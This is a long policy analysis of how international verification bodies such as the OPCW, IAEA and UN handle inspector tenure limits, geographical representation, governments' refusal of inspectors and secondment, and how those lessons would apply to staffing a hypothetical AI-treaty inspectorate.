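Officials' reluctance to record mistakes may be the bigger obstacle. For *NATO's Lessons in Failure* (2018), the political scientist Heidi Hardt studied how NATO remembers its mistakes, using interviews and a survey experiment with 120 senior civilian and military officials. NATO had an office and databases for collecting lessons, but officials often avoided using them to report strategic errors because they thought doing so could damage their reputations. They relied instead on conversations, private notes and personal networks,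 so much of the alliance's memory depended on a few people and could be lost when they moved on.

Inspectors' reports follow a fixed form, which gives them less room to leave things out than military planners have. Still, a team leader who gave way too easily in a dispute over access has little reason to record it in a shared database. The leader might instead tell a younger colleague over dinner on the next mission. A seven-year limit reduces the number of missions that an experienced inspector and a new one can serve on together.

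The limit also gives staff less reason to teach. Someone who will certainly leave next year gains little from spending months training a successor. In 2023 member states tried to change this by adding knowledge management to the criteria the OPCW uses to judge staff who want an extension. The incentive is sound but imperfect, because an extension also requires a need for continuity, which is greatest when someone has taught nobody else to do the job. Managers have to decide whether a person is irreplaceable because the work is rare or because they didn't share what they know.

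### Exceptions since 2011

Member states have loosened the limit repeatedly without changing the number seven. The table covers the exceptions from 2011 onwards.

| Exception | Who can use it | Extra service | Cap on use | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extensions agreed in 2011 | Staff needed to verify the destruction of weapons | Up to ten years in total | None in the 2011 decision | Expired on 29 April 2016 |
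| Rehiring of inspectors, since 2014 | Former inspectors | Up to three years, once | 20% of authorised inspector posts | No other qualified candidate; a break in service |
| One-year extensions, since 2023 | Staff subject to the limit | Up to three years, one at a time | 10 posts | Need for continuity; excellent evaluations |
| General rehiring, since March 2025 | Former staff who had been subject to the limit | Seven years, once | 20 posts | Competition with other candidates; normally three years away |

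The first exception in the table extended the Director-General's temporary power to keep some staff past seven years. That power was due to end in April 2012, the same month as the Convention's final deadline for destroying declared weapons, which the United States and Russia were going to miss. The Conference therefore let the power run for four more years, but only for work connected with destruction, and described this as a one-time measure that set no precedent (OPCW, 2011).

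Two years later, in September 2013, Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons within months, during a civil war, and the OPCW urgently needed extra people. The Executive Council authorised the secretariat to rehire recently departed inspectors at short notice and for a limited time. A job of that size would have strained any inspectorate, so the rehiring does not prove that the limit had left the OPCW short of staff. Turnover even has an advantage in such an emergency. With 103 posts, a seven-year limit produces about 15 former inspectors a year, some of whom may be available for a crisis, whereas a twenty-year limit produces about five.

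In December 2014, the OPCW Conference made rehiring former inspectors a regular power of the Director-General. A former inspector could return only after a full year away, and only if no other qualified candidate with relevant experience was available. The same decision set the three-year maximum and the 20% cap. Governments added that the measure set no precedent for most other categories of staff.

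They have renewed it four times, in 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2024, and adjusted the terms. By 2019 the break in service no longer had a minimum length. The Director-General also had to consider whether promoting a serving inspector would fill the gap before turning to a former one. This condition protects junior inspectors' careers in normal years, but it protected them less after the pandemic because many lacked the experience for promotion.

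In 2024 the OPCW changed the base for its 20% cap on rehired inspectors from serving inspectors to authorised posts. The change matters most just after a wave of departures, because the old cap fell as inspectors left. If 35 of 103 posts were empty, the old formula would allow 13 rehired inspectors (20% of the remaining 68), while the new one would allow 20 (20% of all 103 posts).

If the OPCW used the inspector scheme in full, it would recover much of the lost experience. Suppose 20 of the 103 inspectors are former staff with seven years behind them and the other 83 are spread evenly over a first term. About 54% of the inspectorate would then have at least four years' service, compared with 43% without rehiring and 56% under the nine-year limit that the Director-General requested in 1999. Rehiring would be less efficient than a longer limit for everyone, because people return after a gap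 and some will have taken other jobs, but it would let managers choose whom to bring back.

The one-year extensions that the Conference created on 30 November 2023 avoid the gap altogether. They are open to anyone in the secretariat who is subject to the limit and whose function or project needs continuity, not only to inspectors. They came too late for most of the inspectors who reached the limit that year. They also cover only ten posts across the whole secretariat, so they could not have kept even half of the 21 team leaders.

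General rehiring took longer to agree. New Zealand and Mexico asked for a proposal to go to the Conference in November 2024, and the Conference referred the decision to the Executive Council, which adopted it the following March. Under the OPCW decision, the Director-General designates posts for which former staff may apply in competition with everyone else. The inspector scheme, by contrast, allows a former inspector back only when no other qualified candidate exists. The Director-General may also waive the three-year break if urgent needs require a wider field of candidates.

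The three current powers would cover 50 posts, about a sixth of the OPCW's professional total, if used in full and without overlap. Staff rehired for a second seven years may not be extended again. Governments evidently wanted to keep experienced people without letting any of them make a career there.

### The objection from under-represented regions

Not every government accepted this trade. OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023) describes five meetings that the ambassadors of New Zealand and Panama led that autumn. The vast majority of delegations supported changing the policy, provided the changes were modest and clear and the secretariat applied them correctly. They nearly agreed on one-year extensions, but could not agree on general rehiring because some delegations feared it might further disadvantage under-represented regions.

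The OPCW can rehire only its former inspectors, so the pool of candidates reflects the nationalities it recruited in the past. A country that has never had an inspector there cannot benefit, however good its chemists are. Each returning inspector also fills a post that a newcomer might have taken. With no rehiring and no resignations, the 103 posts would have room for about 15 newcomers a year. If former inspectors held 20 of the posts, there would be room for about 12. Raising the tenure limit to nine years instead would cut the number to 11, so governments would lose a similar number of openings for newcomers for a similar gain in experience.

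General rehiring should have a smaller effect. If former staff held all 20 of its posts for seven years each, they would take about three of the roughly 42 professional vacancies that a seven-year limit would create each year, and they would have won those posts in competition. But past service is an advantage when few outsiders have done the work, and a panel that gives it full weight will often prefer the former staff member.

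Member states have partly offset the exceptions with measures to improve geographical representation. In every rehiring decision since 2014 whose terms are set out above, they asked the Director-General to consider geographical balance. In the inspector decisions, they also asked for training, for example through the OPCW's Associate Programme, that could produce future applicants from countries with little or no chemical industry to declare. On the day it created the one-year extensions, the Conference also adopted an Action Plan on Geographical Representation. A request to consider balance requires little of a Director-General, and training takes years to produce an inspector. A limit on the number of posts is easier for a sceptical government to check, which may be why each of the current powers has one.

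### The reviews due in 2026 and 2027

The Conference had scheduled its next review of inspector rehiring for its 2026 session, which opened in The Hague on 23 November (Times of Oman, *Oman participates in Conference of States Parties*, 2026). News outlets had not widely reported the outcome by early December. The trial period for one-year extensions ended on 30 November. The Council must evaluate the extensions and advise the Conference on whether to continue, change or drop them. Its review of general rehiring follows in 2027.

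Each power affects the need for the others, but separate reviews make it harder to judge them together. In 2023 the secretariat told governments that inspector rehiring would have to continue because they had not agreed on a general scheme. They have since agreed on one, so a government worried about geographical balance can argue that the inspector scheme is no longer necessary.

That exchange would leave the inspectorate worse off. The general scheme's 20 posts have to serve the whole secretariat, while the older scheme allows about 20 for inspectors alone. With the usual three-year break, team leaders who left in 2023 would not have been eligible to return until 2026 without a waiver, after the shortage that governments had forecast for 2023 and 2024. A general scheme would suit the next expected wave of departures better if it let some inspectors who leave in 2030 return within months.

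## Balancing staff by nationality

Governments that object to rehiring usually want a different geographical distribution, meaning the spread of staff posts among nationalities or regional groups. A government may want staff from many countries, which a secretariat can achieve mostly by advertising widely, or a set share of posts for its own nationals, which requires a formula. Many verification agreements also let a government refuse particular inspectors on its own territory, whatever the overall mix of staff. An agency that employs people from a hundred countries can therefore still be prevented from sending its best specialists to a particular site.

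### The United Nations formula

The United Nations Secretariat, which is far larger than any verification secretariat, uses the best-known formula. It calculates a "desirable range" of posts for each member state, and a state counts as under-represented if its nationals hold fewer posts than the range's minimum. Recruiters use the range to guide their priorities, but it reserves no posts for any country.

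The UN introduced the idea in 1948 and at first looked only at what each state paid into the budget. It added membership and population in 1962, and the present weights date from 1988. The United Nations' *Assessment of the system of desirable ranges* (2018) gives the calculation, which comes to this:

midpoint = B × (0.40/N + 0.55c + 0.05p)

Here B is the number of posts in the system, N the number of member states, c the country's share of the regular budget and p its share of the population of all member states. The United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* lists criteria under which c depends mainly on national income. In 2018, with 3,600 posts and 193 members, the membership part alone gave every state about 7.5 posts. The range extends 15% above and below the midpoint, with a minimum margin that widens it for small states.

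In January 2024, the General Assembly kept the system's weights but extended the system to all professional posts on the regular budget except language posts, including those in peacekeeping operations and political missions. This added 1,289 posts. The Assembly also asked for a review every five years. The review was still to come when the Assembly's budget committee discussed staffing in February 2026, according to UN Transcripts' *Fifth Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2026).

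A target for staff numbers by nationality has little effect by itself. According to an advisory committee's report, the United Nations' *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025), China had 152 staff in October 2024 against a target range of 413 to 558. The United States had 435 against a range of 543 to 734, and Japan had 84 against a range of 204 to 276. Kenya, which hosts the UN's headquarters in Africa, had 88 staff against a maximum of 22.

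The Secretary-General's report of October 2025, also titled *Composition of the Secretariat*, covers 2024, when the number of countries within their range rose from 103 to 123. Most of this apparent improvement came from counting more posts. External recruitment to posts in the system fell by 19%, to 104 people, because the UN was short of cash. The wider count also raised the ranges of the largest contributors, and the American shortfall grew from 26 posts to 113.

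The same United Nations report shows that the obstacle is a shortage of applicants. Between 2020 and 2024 each vacancy drew 175 applications on average, of which about one came from a country with no staff in the system. Applicants from under-represented countries had a 0.8% chance of selection, compared with 0.6% for those from over-represented ones. Recruiters may be giving the first group some preference, or that group may contain slightly better candidates, but the difference is too small to make up for the shortage.

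### What the verification bodies use

None of the three verification bodies appears to use the UN formula, though other parts of the UN system have copied it. An older World Health Organization (WHO) paper gives the same weights of 40, 55 and 5%.

The IAEA's founding statute requires the Director General to pay due regard to members' contributions and to a wide geographical basis. The agency therefore compares each region's share of staff with its share of the budget. In June 2025, by the IAEA's count, the Far East was 52 posts short and North America 31 short. Western Europe supplied 33% of the regular professional staff, Eastern Europe 17%, Africa 11.5% and North America 11%. Of the 180 member states, 72 had nobody in a regular post.

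On this measure, the United States belongs to an under-represented region, although its 98 nationals form the largest group. The members who asked for this analysis also want more staff from developing countries, which contribute little money and held 35% of the posts. Filling a single vacancy can rarely serve both aims. Location also matters, as Austria, the host country, had 62 professional staff, more than China and Japan together.

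The IAEA has had some success in finding candidates from unrepresented and under-represented countries. Applications from these countries rose from 5,801 to 8,157 from one two-year period to the next. In the later period, managers recommended 131 of the applicants and the agency offered jobs to 41% of them, or about 54 people, up from about 23 in the earlier period.

The CTBTO states its aim in more general terms. The treaty makes the Executive Secretary responsible for equitable geographical representation (VCDNP, *Governing the Atom Brief 7*, 2024), and the CTBTO's annual report refers to the "broadest possible geographical representation" (CTBTO, 2026). In July 2025, its staff came from 92 countries (CTBTO, 2025).

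The OPCW has no formula for national shares either. Its Director-General told member states in *Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (2010) that appointments rested exclusively on the Convention's hiring paragraph, which puts competence first. In February 2010 the OPCW had 326 professional staff from 76 countries. The group of Western European and other states, which includes the United States, supplied 39%, Asia 27%, Eastern Europe 17%, Africa 11% and Latin America 6%.

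These figures are out of date, because nearly everyone counted must have left under the seven-year limit. They still show how much the mix of nationalities can differ from a formula's shares when hiring doesn't follow one. India had 30 professional staff, more than any other country, while Britain and the United States had 22 each. A formula using today's UN shares would have given India five or six. The difference may be due to India's large chemical industry and its many chemists who work in English, neither of which is counted in a formula based mostly on budget contributions.

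### The Action Plan of 2023

The imbalance between regions led OPCW member states to set up a working group in July 2023, which met five times that autumn. Its chair, Ambassador Jaime Moscoso Valenzuela of Chile, stresses in OPCW's *Report by the Chairperson of the Working Group on Geographical Representation* (2023) that the proposals had to keep competence the priority and leave the secretariat's workload largely unchanged. OPCW's resulting *Action Plan on Geographical Representation* (2023) therefore focuses on who applies for jobs.

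The OPCW's most specific measure applies when any one region has supplied less than 15% of the candidates by the time a vacancy first closes. The secretariat may then extend the advertisement and alert governments. The OPCW's members form five regional groups, so an even split would be 20% each. Regions probably fall below 15% often, since Africa and Latin America each supplied less than that share of the staff in 2010 and may well supply a similar share of applicants.

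A minimum number of qualified applicants from each region would be a better test than a percentage of whether the panel has a real choice. If 40 of 300 applicants are African, Africa's share is 13%, which triggers an extension even though 40 candidates may be plenty. If three of 20 applicants are African, the share is exactly 15% and there is no extension. Extensions also keep posts empty for longer, a drawback for an organisation whose tenure limit already produces a steady stream of vacancies.

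Other measures concern candidates' chances after they apply. Selection panels should include people from different regional groups, every candidate should receive interview training material, and unsuccessful finalists should get feedback. The plan also raised the internship stipend by 20% and called for trust funds to pay for junior professional officers and fellows from under-represented regions. In the long run this money may matter more than the trigger, because unpaid or poorly paid entry jobs favour people from rich countries.

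In March 2024, the Executive Council approved a detailed programme and a way of monitoring it (OPCW, *Implementation of the Action Plan on Geographical Representation*, 2024). The Conference was to review progress every year from that November. Two years after the Conference adopted the plan, large developing countries were still pressing for results. In *China's Position Paper on Upholding Multilateralism, Solidarity and Cooperation at the OPCW* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for the OPCW to implement the plan so that people from developing countries have a better chance of a post. In its statement to the Conference, *Implementation of the Action Plan on Geographical Representation*, India said that efforts should continue and offered to help train candidates. Neither government pointed to a measured change in the mix of staff.

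### Refusing an inspector

Before an inspector can work in a country, the secretariat has to designate them for it by submitting their name and giving the government a chance to object. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, the OPCW sends every member state its inspectors' names, nationalities and ranks. Each inspector counts as accepted unless the government objects in writing within 30 days of acknowledging the list. The government doesn't have to give a reason.

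A government may also object later to an inspector it has already accepted, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the government can't have a designated inspector removed from the team. These rules prevent a government from using an objection to delay an imminent inspection. If refusals leave too few inspectors, the Director-General can take the matter to the Executive Council.

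The standard nuclear safeguards agreement gives governments more power. The IAEA proposes an inspector, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. If the state later asks the agency to withdraw an inspector's designation, the Director General must do so at once. Under the agreement, the agency's Board of Governors considers repeated refusals that hinder inspections, but the inspector stays out in the meantime.

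Iran used this power on 16 September 2023, when it withdrew the designation of several IAEA inspectors. It had recently removed another. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023) that the decision removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. They had rare knowledge of uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for reactors or bombs. Grossi condemned the decision as "disproportionate and unprecedented" but conceded that the safeguards agreement formally allowed it.

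Iran's foreign ministry described the exclusion of IAEA inspectors as retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* reports that Grossi complained to the agency's board in November, but the board took no action against Iran at that meeting.

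When a state refused some of its inspectors, the IAEA could send others because its staff came from many countries, but it could not replace the lost experience. A refusal does the most damage when a few people hold most of the knowledge. An organisation can reduce this risk by training specialists from several countries in each rare skill, though this costs more than training whoever is best placed to learn it.

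### Does balance improve verification?

Governments that favour balance say it makes a secretariat legitimate. India told the OPCW's members that equitable representation was essential to preserving the organisation's "universal and inclusive character". A government accused of cheating would probably find it harder to dismiss a report as a rival's work if the inspectors came from several regions, though this is hard to test. Governments that argue for balance also stand to gain posts for their nationals, and the Iranian case shows that a varied staff does not guarantee access.

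This argument is in some tension with the rule that staff take no instructions from any government. If inspectors serve only the organisation, their nationality should not affect the findings. A better reason for variety, given in a 1947 UN resolution, is to avoid "undue predominance of national practices". Inspectors trained in the same country may share habits and blind spots even if none of them is disloyal. A team that includes people trained elsewhere is more likely to notice them.

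Critics answer that balance narrows the field of candidates. How much depends on the rule. Suppose that ability is spread equally across countries and a panel can always identify the best applicant. The best of n applicants will, on average, be n/(n+1) of the way up the distribution of ability. The IAEA receives about 142 applications for each professional vacancy, so its best applicant would on average be at about the 99th percentile. If it reserved the post for a region that supplied 14 of them, the best would be at about the 93rd. If it reserved the post for a country that supplied one, that applicant would on average be at the 50th.

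Reserving posts for regions therefore does fairly little harm to recruitment when many people can do the job, but reserving them for single countries does a lot. The harm also rises steeply when the skills are rare. If only five of the 142 applicants can do the work, and a region supplies a tenth of such people, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five comes from that region. Extending an advertisement avoids both problems because it adds candidates without excluding any.

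The vacancies from a tenure limit can help an organisation balance its staff by nationality. At the end of 2024 the UN needed 654 more people from unrepresented and under-represented countries to bring every member within range. It had recruited 35 from outside the organisation that year. At that pace, reaching the target would take nearly nineteen years, even if none of the recruits or their compatriots left. An organisation that replaces everyone within seven years can change its mix much faster, provided it has the money to fill the posts.

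But the gains can also disappear within seven years. Under a strict limit, everyone on staff was hired in the past seven years, so a region keeps its share only if the organisation keeps hiring from it at the same rate. A few years of careless recruitment can undo the balance that the limit made possible.

### A hundred posts in an AI inspectorate

The people with the scarcest AI skills are concentrated in the United States and China. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied researchers who had papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field. About 42% worked at American institutions and 28% at Chinese ones. By country of first degree, a rough guide to nationality, 47% came from China and 18% from the United States.

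These figures are four years old, and the share working in China had more than doubled since the think tank's previous count in 2019. They also leave out engineers who do not publish, including many at the companies that build the largest models. Still, they are good enough to compare a formula's allocation of posts with the supply of experts. The first column of figures below applies the midpoints of the UN's 2024 ranges to an inspectorate of 100 professional posts.

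| | Posts under the UN formula | Posts in proportion to where researchers work | Posts in proportion to where they took a first degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12.5 | 42 | 18 |
| China | 9.5 | 28 | 47 |
| All other countries | 78 | 30 | 35 |

The formula would give 78 posts to countries that supply about a third of the researchers. Most of those countries would get less than one post each, since the membership part is only a fifth of a post per state. The UN's margins would not help, because the minimum margin adopted in 1988 was 4.8 posts either way, more than the share of any country except the United States and China. A small inspectorate would do better to set targets for regions.

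The conflict is smaller than it appears in the table if only about a quarter of the posts need machine-learning or hardware engineers. Suppose the inspectorate fills 25 specialist posts in proportion to where researchers work. Ten or eleven would go to people from the United States and about seven to people from China, both within the formula's totals for the whole staff. The other countries would take most of the remaining 75 posts, as lawyers, interpreters, security officers and team leaders. If the specialist posts were instead allocated by where researchers earned their first degree, China would supply about twelve of the 25, a little above its total under the formula.

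Governments look at which posts their nationals get, as well as how many. IAEA members have asked for more staff from developing countries in senior posts and in posts that need particular skills. They would be unlikely to accept an AI inspectorate in which Americans and Chinese did the technical work and everyone else worked in support roles. The inspectorate would have to train specialists from other countries, which would take years.

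Companies in the United States design most of the leading AI chips, but factories in Taiwan, which is not a member of the UN, make most of the advanced ones. If an AI agreement copied the Chemical Weapons Convention and allowed only citizens of its member states to serve, it could shut out many of the engineers who know best how the chips are made. China would probably resist any wording that let them in as nationals of a separate state. Negotiators could avoid the question by allowing the inspectorate to hire citizens of non-members as consultants.

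### Could Americans and Chinese inspect each other?

American and Soviet (later Russian) officers inspected each other's nuclear bases under bilateral treaties from 1988, so rivalry alone does not rule out inspections by the other side's nationals. Those inspectors mostly counted and measured weapons, whereas an expert who examines a training run may learn how the developer built the model and will remember it after leaving. American export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, so the United States would need to make an exception for inspectors.

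Checking chips' serial numbers reveals little that a rival developer could use, so American inspectors could probably do it in China and Chinese inspectors in the United States. Inspecting models and training records is more sensitive, and both governments would probably insist on inspectors from third countries. They could enforce this through a right to refuse inspectors, even if the agreement had no rules on nationality.

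The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further for challenge inspections by barring nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from the team. If an AI agreement copied this rule and the United States accused China, only specialists from other countries could go, which in the example above means seven to nine of the 25. If China then refused a third of them, as Iran did with the most experienced inspectors assigned to it, five or six would be left to cover every technical skill the inspection required.

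This gives an AI inspectorate a practical reason, apart from fairness, to recruit beyond the two countries. British, Canadian, French, Indian or Singaporean specialists may be harder to find, but they are more likely to be able to work at both American and Chinese sites. American and Chinese experts could still design tests and check each other's analysis at headquarters, where a right to refuse inspectors on national territory does not apply. But each government would want to limit how much of its companies' confidential material the other's nationals could see there.

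An AI agreement would also need tighter rules on refusing inspectors than the standard nuclear agreement has. It could copy the chemical convention's 30-day delay and its ban on removing inspectors once an inspection has been announced. It could also require each government to keep a minimum number of accepted specialists in every technical field, so that a government could refuse someone it distrusted only if enough others with the same skill remained.

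## Secondment and independence from governments

Besides refusing an inspector, a government can influence a secretariat through secondment, because a secondee works for the organisation but keeps a post, and often a salary, at home. Secondment is also one of the quickest ways to bring a rare skill into a secretariat.

### Three tests

Organisations use "secondment" for different arrangements. In the United Nations' *Secondment from government service*, part of a staff manual, a secondee is a government official whom the UN itself appoints and pays for a limited period. The official keeps rights to a job, advancement and a pension at home. The European Commission's seconded national experts mostly stay on their home employer's payroll, and the Commission adds an allowance. To judge how far someone depends on a government, it is more useful to know who pays them, who instructs them, and who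 decides whether they go home or stay on than to know that they are called a secondee.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who instructs | Who decides on return or renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official who resigned before joining | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation decides on renewal; no post is waiting at home |
| Official on unpaid leave | The organisation | The organisation | The home government controls the post at home |
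| Staff member with a top-up from home | Both | The organisation | The organisation decides on renewal, but the government can stop the top-up |
| Staff member who hands salary to the government | The organisation, though the government keeps part | The organisation on paper | Usually the government |
| Expert on loan at a government's expense | The government | The organisation | The government can decline to extend the loan |

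An official on unpaid leave still depends on the home government, which spends nothing and gives no orders but will decide the official's next posting and perhaps the rest of their career. The UN manual treats leave from another employer as a possible conflict of interest and calls for a three-way agreement between the UN, the government and the staff member. Officials who want to avoid secondment must show that they have resigned and that the government accepted the resignation, so a government could keep someone on secondment by not accepting it.

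The risk from a government salary top-up depends on its size. Few people would slant a report to protect an extra 5% of salary, but an inspector who relies on a government for half the household income has a stronger motive to do so. The OPCW's restriction on government pay covers both cases.

The last test is the easiest to overlook because contracts and payslips record only the other two. Under the UN manual, the government must agree by diplomatic note before a secondment starts and before any extension. It can therefore end a secondee's service by withholding the note, which it cannot do to an ordinary staff member.

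### The duty to take no instructions

Article 100 of the UN Charter bars staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government or other outside authority, and requires them to avoid conduct that would reflect on their position as international officials. It also commits member states to respect the staff's exclusively international character and not to try to influence them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the IAEA's statute and the nuclear test ban treaty all repeat both duties, but where the Charter forbids instructions from any outside "authority", these later treaties refer to any outside "source". The later wording would suit an AI agreement better because it clearly covers companies, which may not count as authorities.

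An organisation can discipline a staff member who takes instructions from a government, but it can do little to the government beyond complaining. Article 100 also does not address who will employ the staff member afterwards. The diplomats who planned the UN in 1945 saw this problem and concluded that officials could not fully put the international interest first if their governments had only lent them and still controlled their futures.

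In a 1961 lecture at Oxford, UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld said that a reasonable number of secondees was valuable, especially for short diplomatic or technical tasks. But he warned that a secretariat with more than about a third of its staff on short-term loan would struggle to serve only international interests. Some governments were then pressing for secondment to become the normal way of staffing the UN.

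### Soviet staff at the UN

The Soviet Union took secondment furthest. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel* (1987) cites Secretariat figures from 1986 showing that all Soviet nationals on its staff had fixed-term contracts, compared with 32% of Chinese nationals, 18.5% of French, 16.4% of American and 14% of British. Fixed terms alone do not make staff secondees, since the OPCW offers no other kind of contract. But the Soviet government also required its nationals to come on loan from its own service, so all of them depended on it for their next job.

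The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985) counts 773 Soviet nationals across the UN system in 1984, including 69 at the IAEA. According to the report, Soviet diplomatic missions directed these staff and reviewed their work, and about a quarter were intelligence officers.

Soviet missions controlled the pay of Soviet employees at the UN. Each employee handed their whole UN salary to a finance clerk and received back the mission's rate for their rank plus 10%, with some help towards rent if they lived outside the Soviet compound. The report traces the practice to the early 1960s, when the ambassador in Vienna complained that young diplomats at international organisations earned three times his salary. It estimates that the government gained $20 million a year, or about $26,000 per employee.

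American intelligence agencies wrote the report about their main adversary, and outsiders could not check figures such as the share of spies. But Arkady Shevchenko, the top Soviet official at the UN until he defected in 1978, described the staff's loyalties in similar terms. He wrote that Soviet nationals who took the UN oath had to perjure themselves, according to the New York Times' *Spying at the U.N* (1985). In 1986 the FBI arrested Gennady Zakharov, a Soviet physicist on the UN staff, on espionage charges.

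The United States also put pressure on staff, through a loyalty programme that investigated Americans working for international organisations from 1953. A federal court declared the programme unconstitutional in April 1986, and Schwebel, an American, welcomed the ruling.

### The Yakimetz case

Vladimir Yakimetz joined the UN in 1977 as a reviser of Russian translations and later moved to a planning office. His final contract, which ran to 26 December 1983, stated that he was on secondment from the Soviet government. On 8 February 1983 his department head told Yakimetz that he intended to request an extension for him. Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States the next day, and the day after that he resigned from his Soviet posts.

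The UN then barred him from its headquarters for the rest of his contract, though his performance ratings were excellent. He asked for a career appointment, citing a General Assembly resolution that promised "every reasonable consideration" to fixed-term staff after five years' good service. The UN refused, explaining in a letter of 21 December 1983 that his position differed from that of most staff because his contract was based on a secondment. A senior aide to the Secretary-General told the *New York Times* that an extension needed Soviet consent and that the Soviets had refused.

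The Secretary-General took a different position before the UN's Administrative Tribunal. He accepted that no legal obstacle had prevented a career appointment and said that he had given the request reasonable consideration, and the Tribunal believed him. It held that renewing the secondment would have required Soviet consent, but it treated a career appointment as a separate matter within the Secretary-General's discretion.

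The International Court of Justice reviewed the judgment in an advisory opinion in May 1987. According to the United Nations (1987) summary, the judges agreed unanimously that the Tribunal had dealt with the question of a legal obstacle, and found by 11 votes to 3 that it had made no error of law relating to the Charter. The Court declined to retry the facts. It also noted that, even if there were evidence that a member state had put improper pressure on the Secretary-General, it would not have been the Tribunal's role to rule on that state's conduct.

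Schwebel, one of the three dissenters, thought the letter of 21 December settled the matter. In it, the UN told Yakimetz that he could not receive consideration because he was a secondee, and nobody produced evidence that he had received any. Schwebel argued that if the Secretary-General let Soviet objections decide the case, he had given a government part of his responsibility for the staff. The dissent is more convincing on the facts because the UN's later account contradicts what it wrote at the time.

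Canada had proposed a simpler rule to the Court, under which secondment gives an official the right to go home afterwards, and the government's opinion may be relevant to an appointment but is not a veto. The Court did not decide whether a state may insist that all its nationals come on secondment.

A similar dispute arose within three years. The United Nations Administrative Tribunal's *Judgement No. 482* concerned three Chinese verbatim reporters whose letters of appointment said they were on secondment. Their department recommended them for career-track posts in 1989. The personnel office instead asked China for a two-year extension, and China agreed to less than four months and promised to recommend successors. The three had protested against the Chinese government's treatment of student demonstrators and said they had refused its demands for their salaries.

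The UN defended letting the three staff members go partly by arguing that Chinese diplomats had to trust the people who recorded their speeches. A verification secretariat could not accept that reasoning, because any government under inspection could then demand staff it trusted. Knox (1991), in *Qiu v. Secretary-General of the United Nations*, reports that the three later received career appointments. The UN had treated one of them as a government's employee on the basis of a few words in a letter of appointment, although he denied ever having worked for the Chinese government.

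### Free staff in the 1990s

Western governments sent people too, usually at their own expense. The UN calls staff paid for by their governments gratis personnel. The number of peacekeeping troops rose from about 11,000 at the start of 1992 to more than 70,000 by the end of 1994. The UN was short of money during this period because several members, above all the United States, had not paid their dues. Headquarters needed military planners at once, and governments offered serving officers for free. At the peak, the peacekeeping department had more than a hundred such officers. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia borrowed investigators and lawyers in the same way.

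Developing countries objected that only rich states could afford to lend officers to the UN in New York and pay their salaries. Those states gained a place in planning operations, while countries that supplied many of the troops did not. The rules on geographical distribution did not apply to loaned officers, because they held no regular posts. Each free officer also weakened the case for a budget that would let the UN hire its own.

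The General Assembly's budget committee debated the matter over several meetings in March 1997, summarised in United Nations (1997) press releases. Speaking for the European Union, the Dutch delegate defended the practice, arguing that governments generally lent people in response to the Assembly's own requests and that several Assembly resolutions had approved of it. That was a fair answer on procedure, but it did not address the complaint about influence.

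The developing countries largely got what they wanted in resolution 51/243, the UN General Assembly's *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997). It provides that free staff are no substitute for recruitment to approved posts and that the UN should not seek them to save money. It leaves existing schemes, such as those for junior professional officers, mostly unchanged. The Secretary-General may accept other free staff in two situations. One is a very specialised job for which the UN has no expertise of its own, once the Assembly has approved a budget. The other is urgent, temporary help with a new or expanded task.

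By early 1999 the peacekeeping department had sent home nearly all its loaned officers, and the new posts did not fully replace them. In 2000 a UN panel led by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi found that 32 military officers at headquarters were planning for and guiding 27,000 troops. Governments had ended the loans without paying for enough permanent staff, so both the resolution and their budget decisions contributed to the shortage.

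The resolution binds the UN Secretariat, but independent agencies such as the IAEA make their own rules and still use cost-free experts. The resolution's exception for very specialised work would cover many of the engineers an AI inspectorate needs, so a government that wanted to lend them could truthfully say that the organisation had nobody else to do the work.

### Two inspectorates for Iraq

The UN has tried both methods on the same verification job. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM relied mainly on experts whom governments lent and paid. This let it start quickly, and a chemical weapons team was inspecting sites in Iraq by June. Governments could also supply people who had built or destroyed such weapons, when the OPCW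 did not yet exist.

Many of these experts came from defence ministries, and UNSCOM also needed national intelligence because Iraq was hiding things. In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had placed agents and listening equipment among the inspection teams for three years, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq, which had long called the inspectors spies, had already stopped admitting them, and UNSCOM never returned.

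Resolution 1284 of December 1999 replaced the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The Washington Institute notes that France, Russia and China abstained even though the drafters had softened the text to meet French and Russian concerns. The resolution required staff to be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter.

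The United Nations (2000) plan for UNMOVIC set rules to keep its staff independent of governments. The UN would pay the staff, and experts from a roster would get UN contracts for each mission. Cost-free experts could serve only in special circumstances, with the Executive Chairman's express approval. Governments could pass intelligence to the chairman or to one designated office, but UNMOVIC could not pass any back, although the office could ask for clarification.

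The governments that lent staff to UNSCOM chose whom to send. A British minister's reply in Hansard (2002) suggests that the rules changed governments' role under UNMOVIC. Asked how many Britons worked for the commission, he said that the government was aware of seven full-time staff and that the commission did not have to tell Britain whom it hired or what qualifications they had.

UNMOVIC also had to train its own staff because it could no longer borrow trained people from governments. Its courses covered weapons technology, civilian industry, monitoring methods, safety, Iraqi history, religion and culture, and how to handle hostile encounters. The second course had 58 participants of about 23 nationalities, and UNMOVIC expected to add 49 people to its roster when the course ended (UNMOVIC 2000). The roster later grew to more than 300. In January 2003 the commission had about 100 inspectors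 in Iraq.

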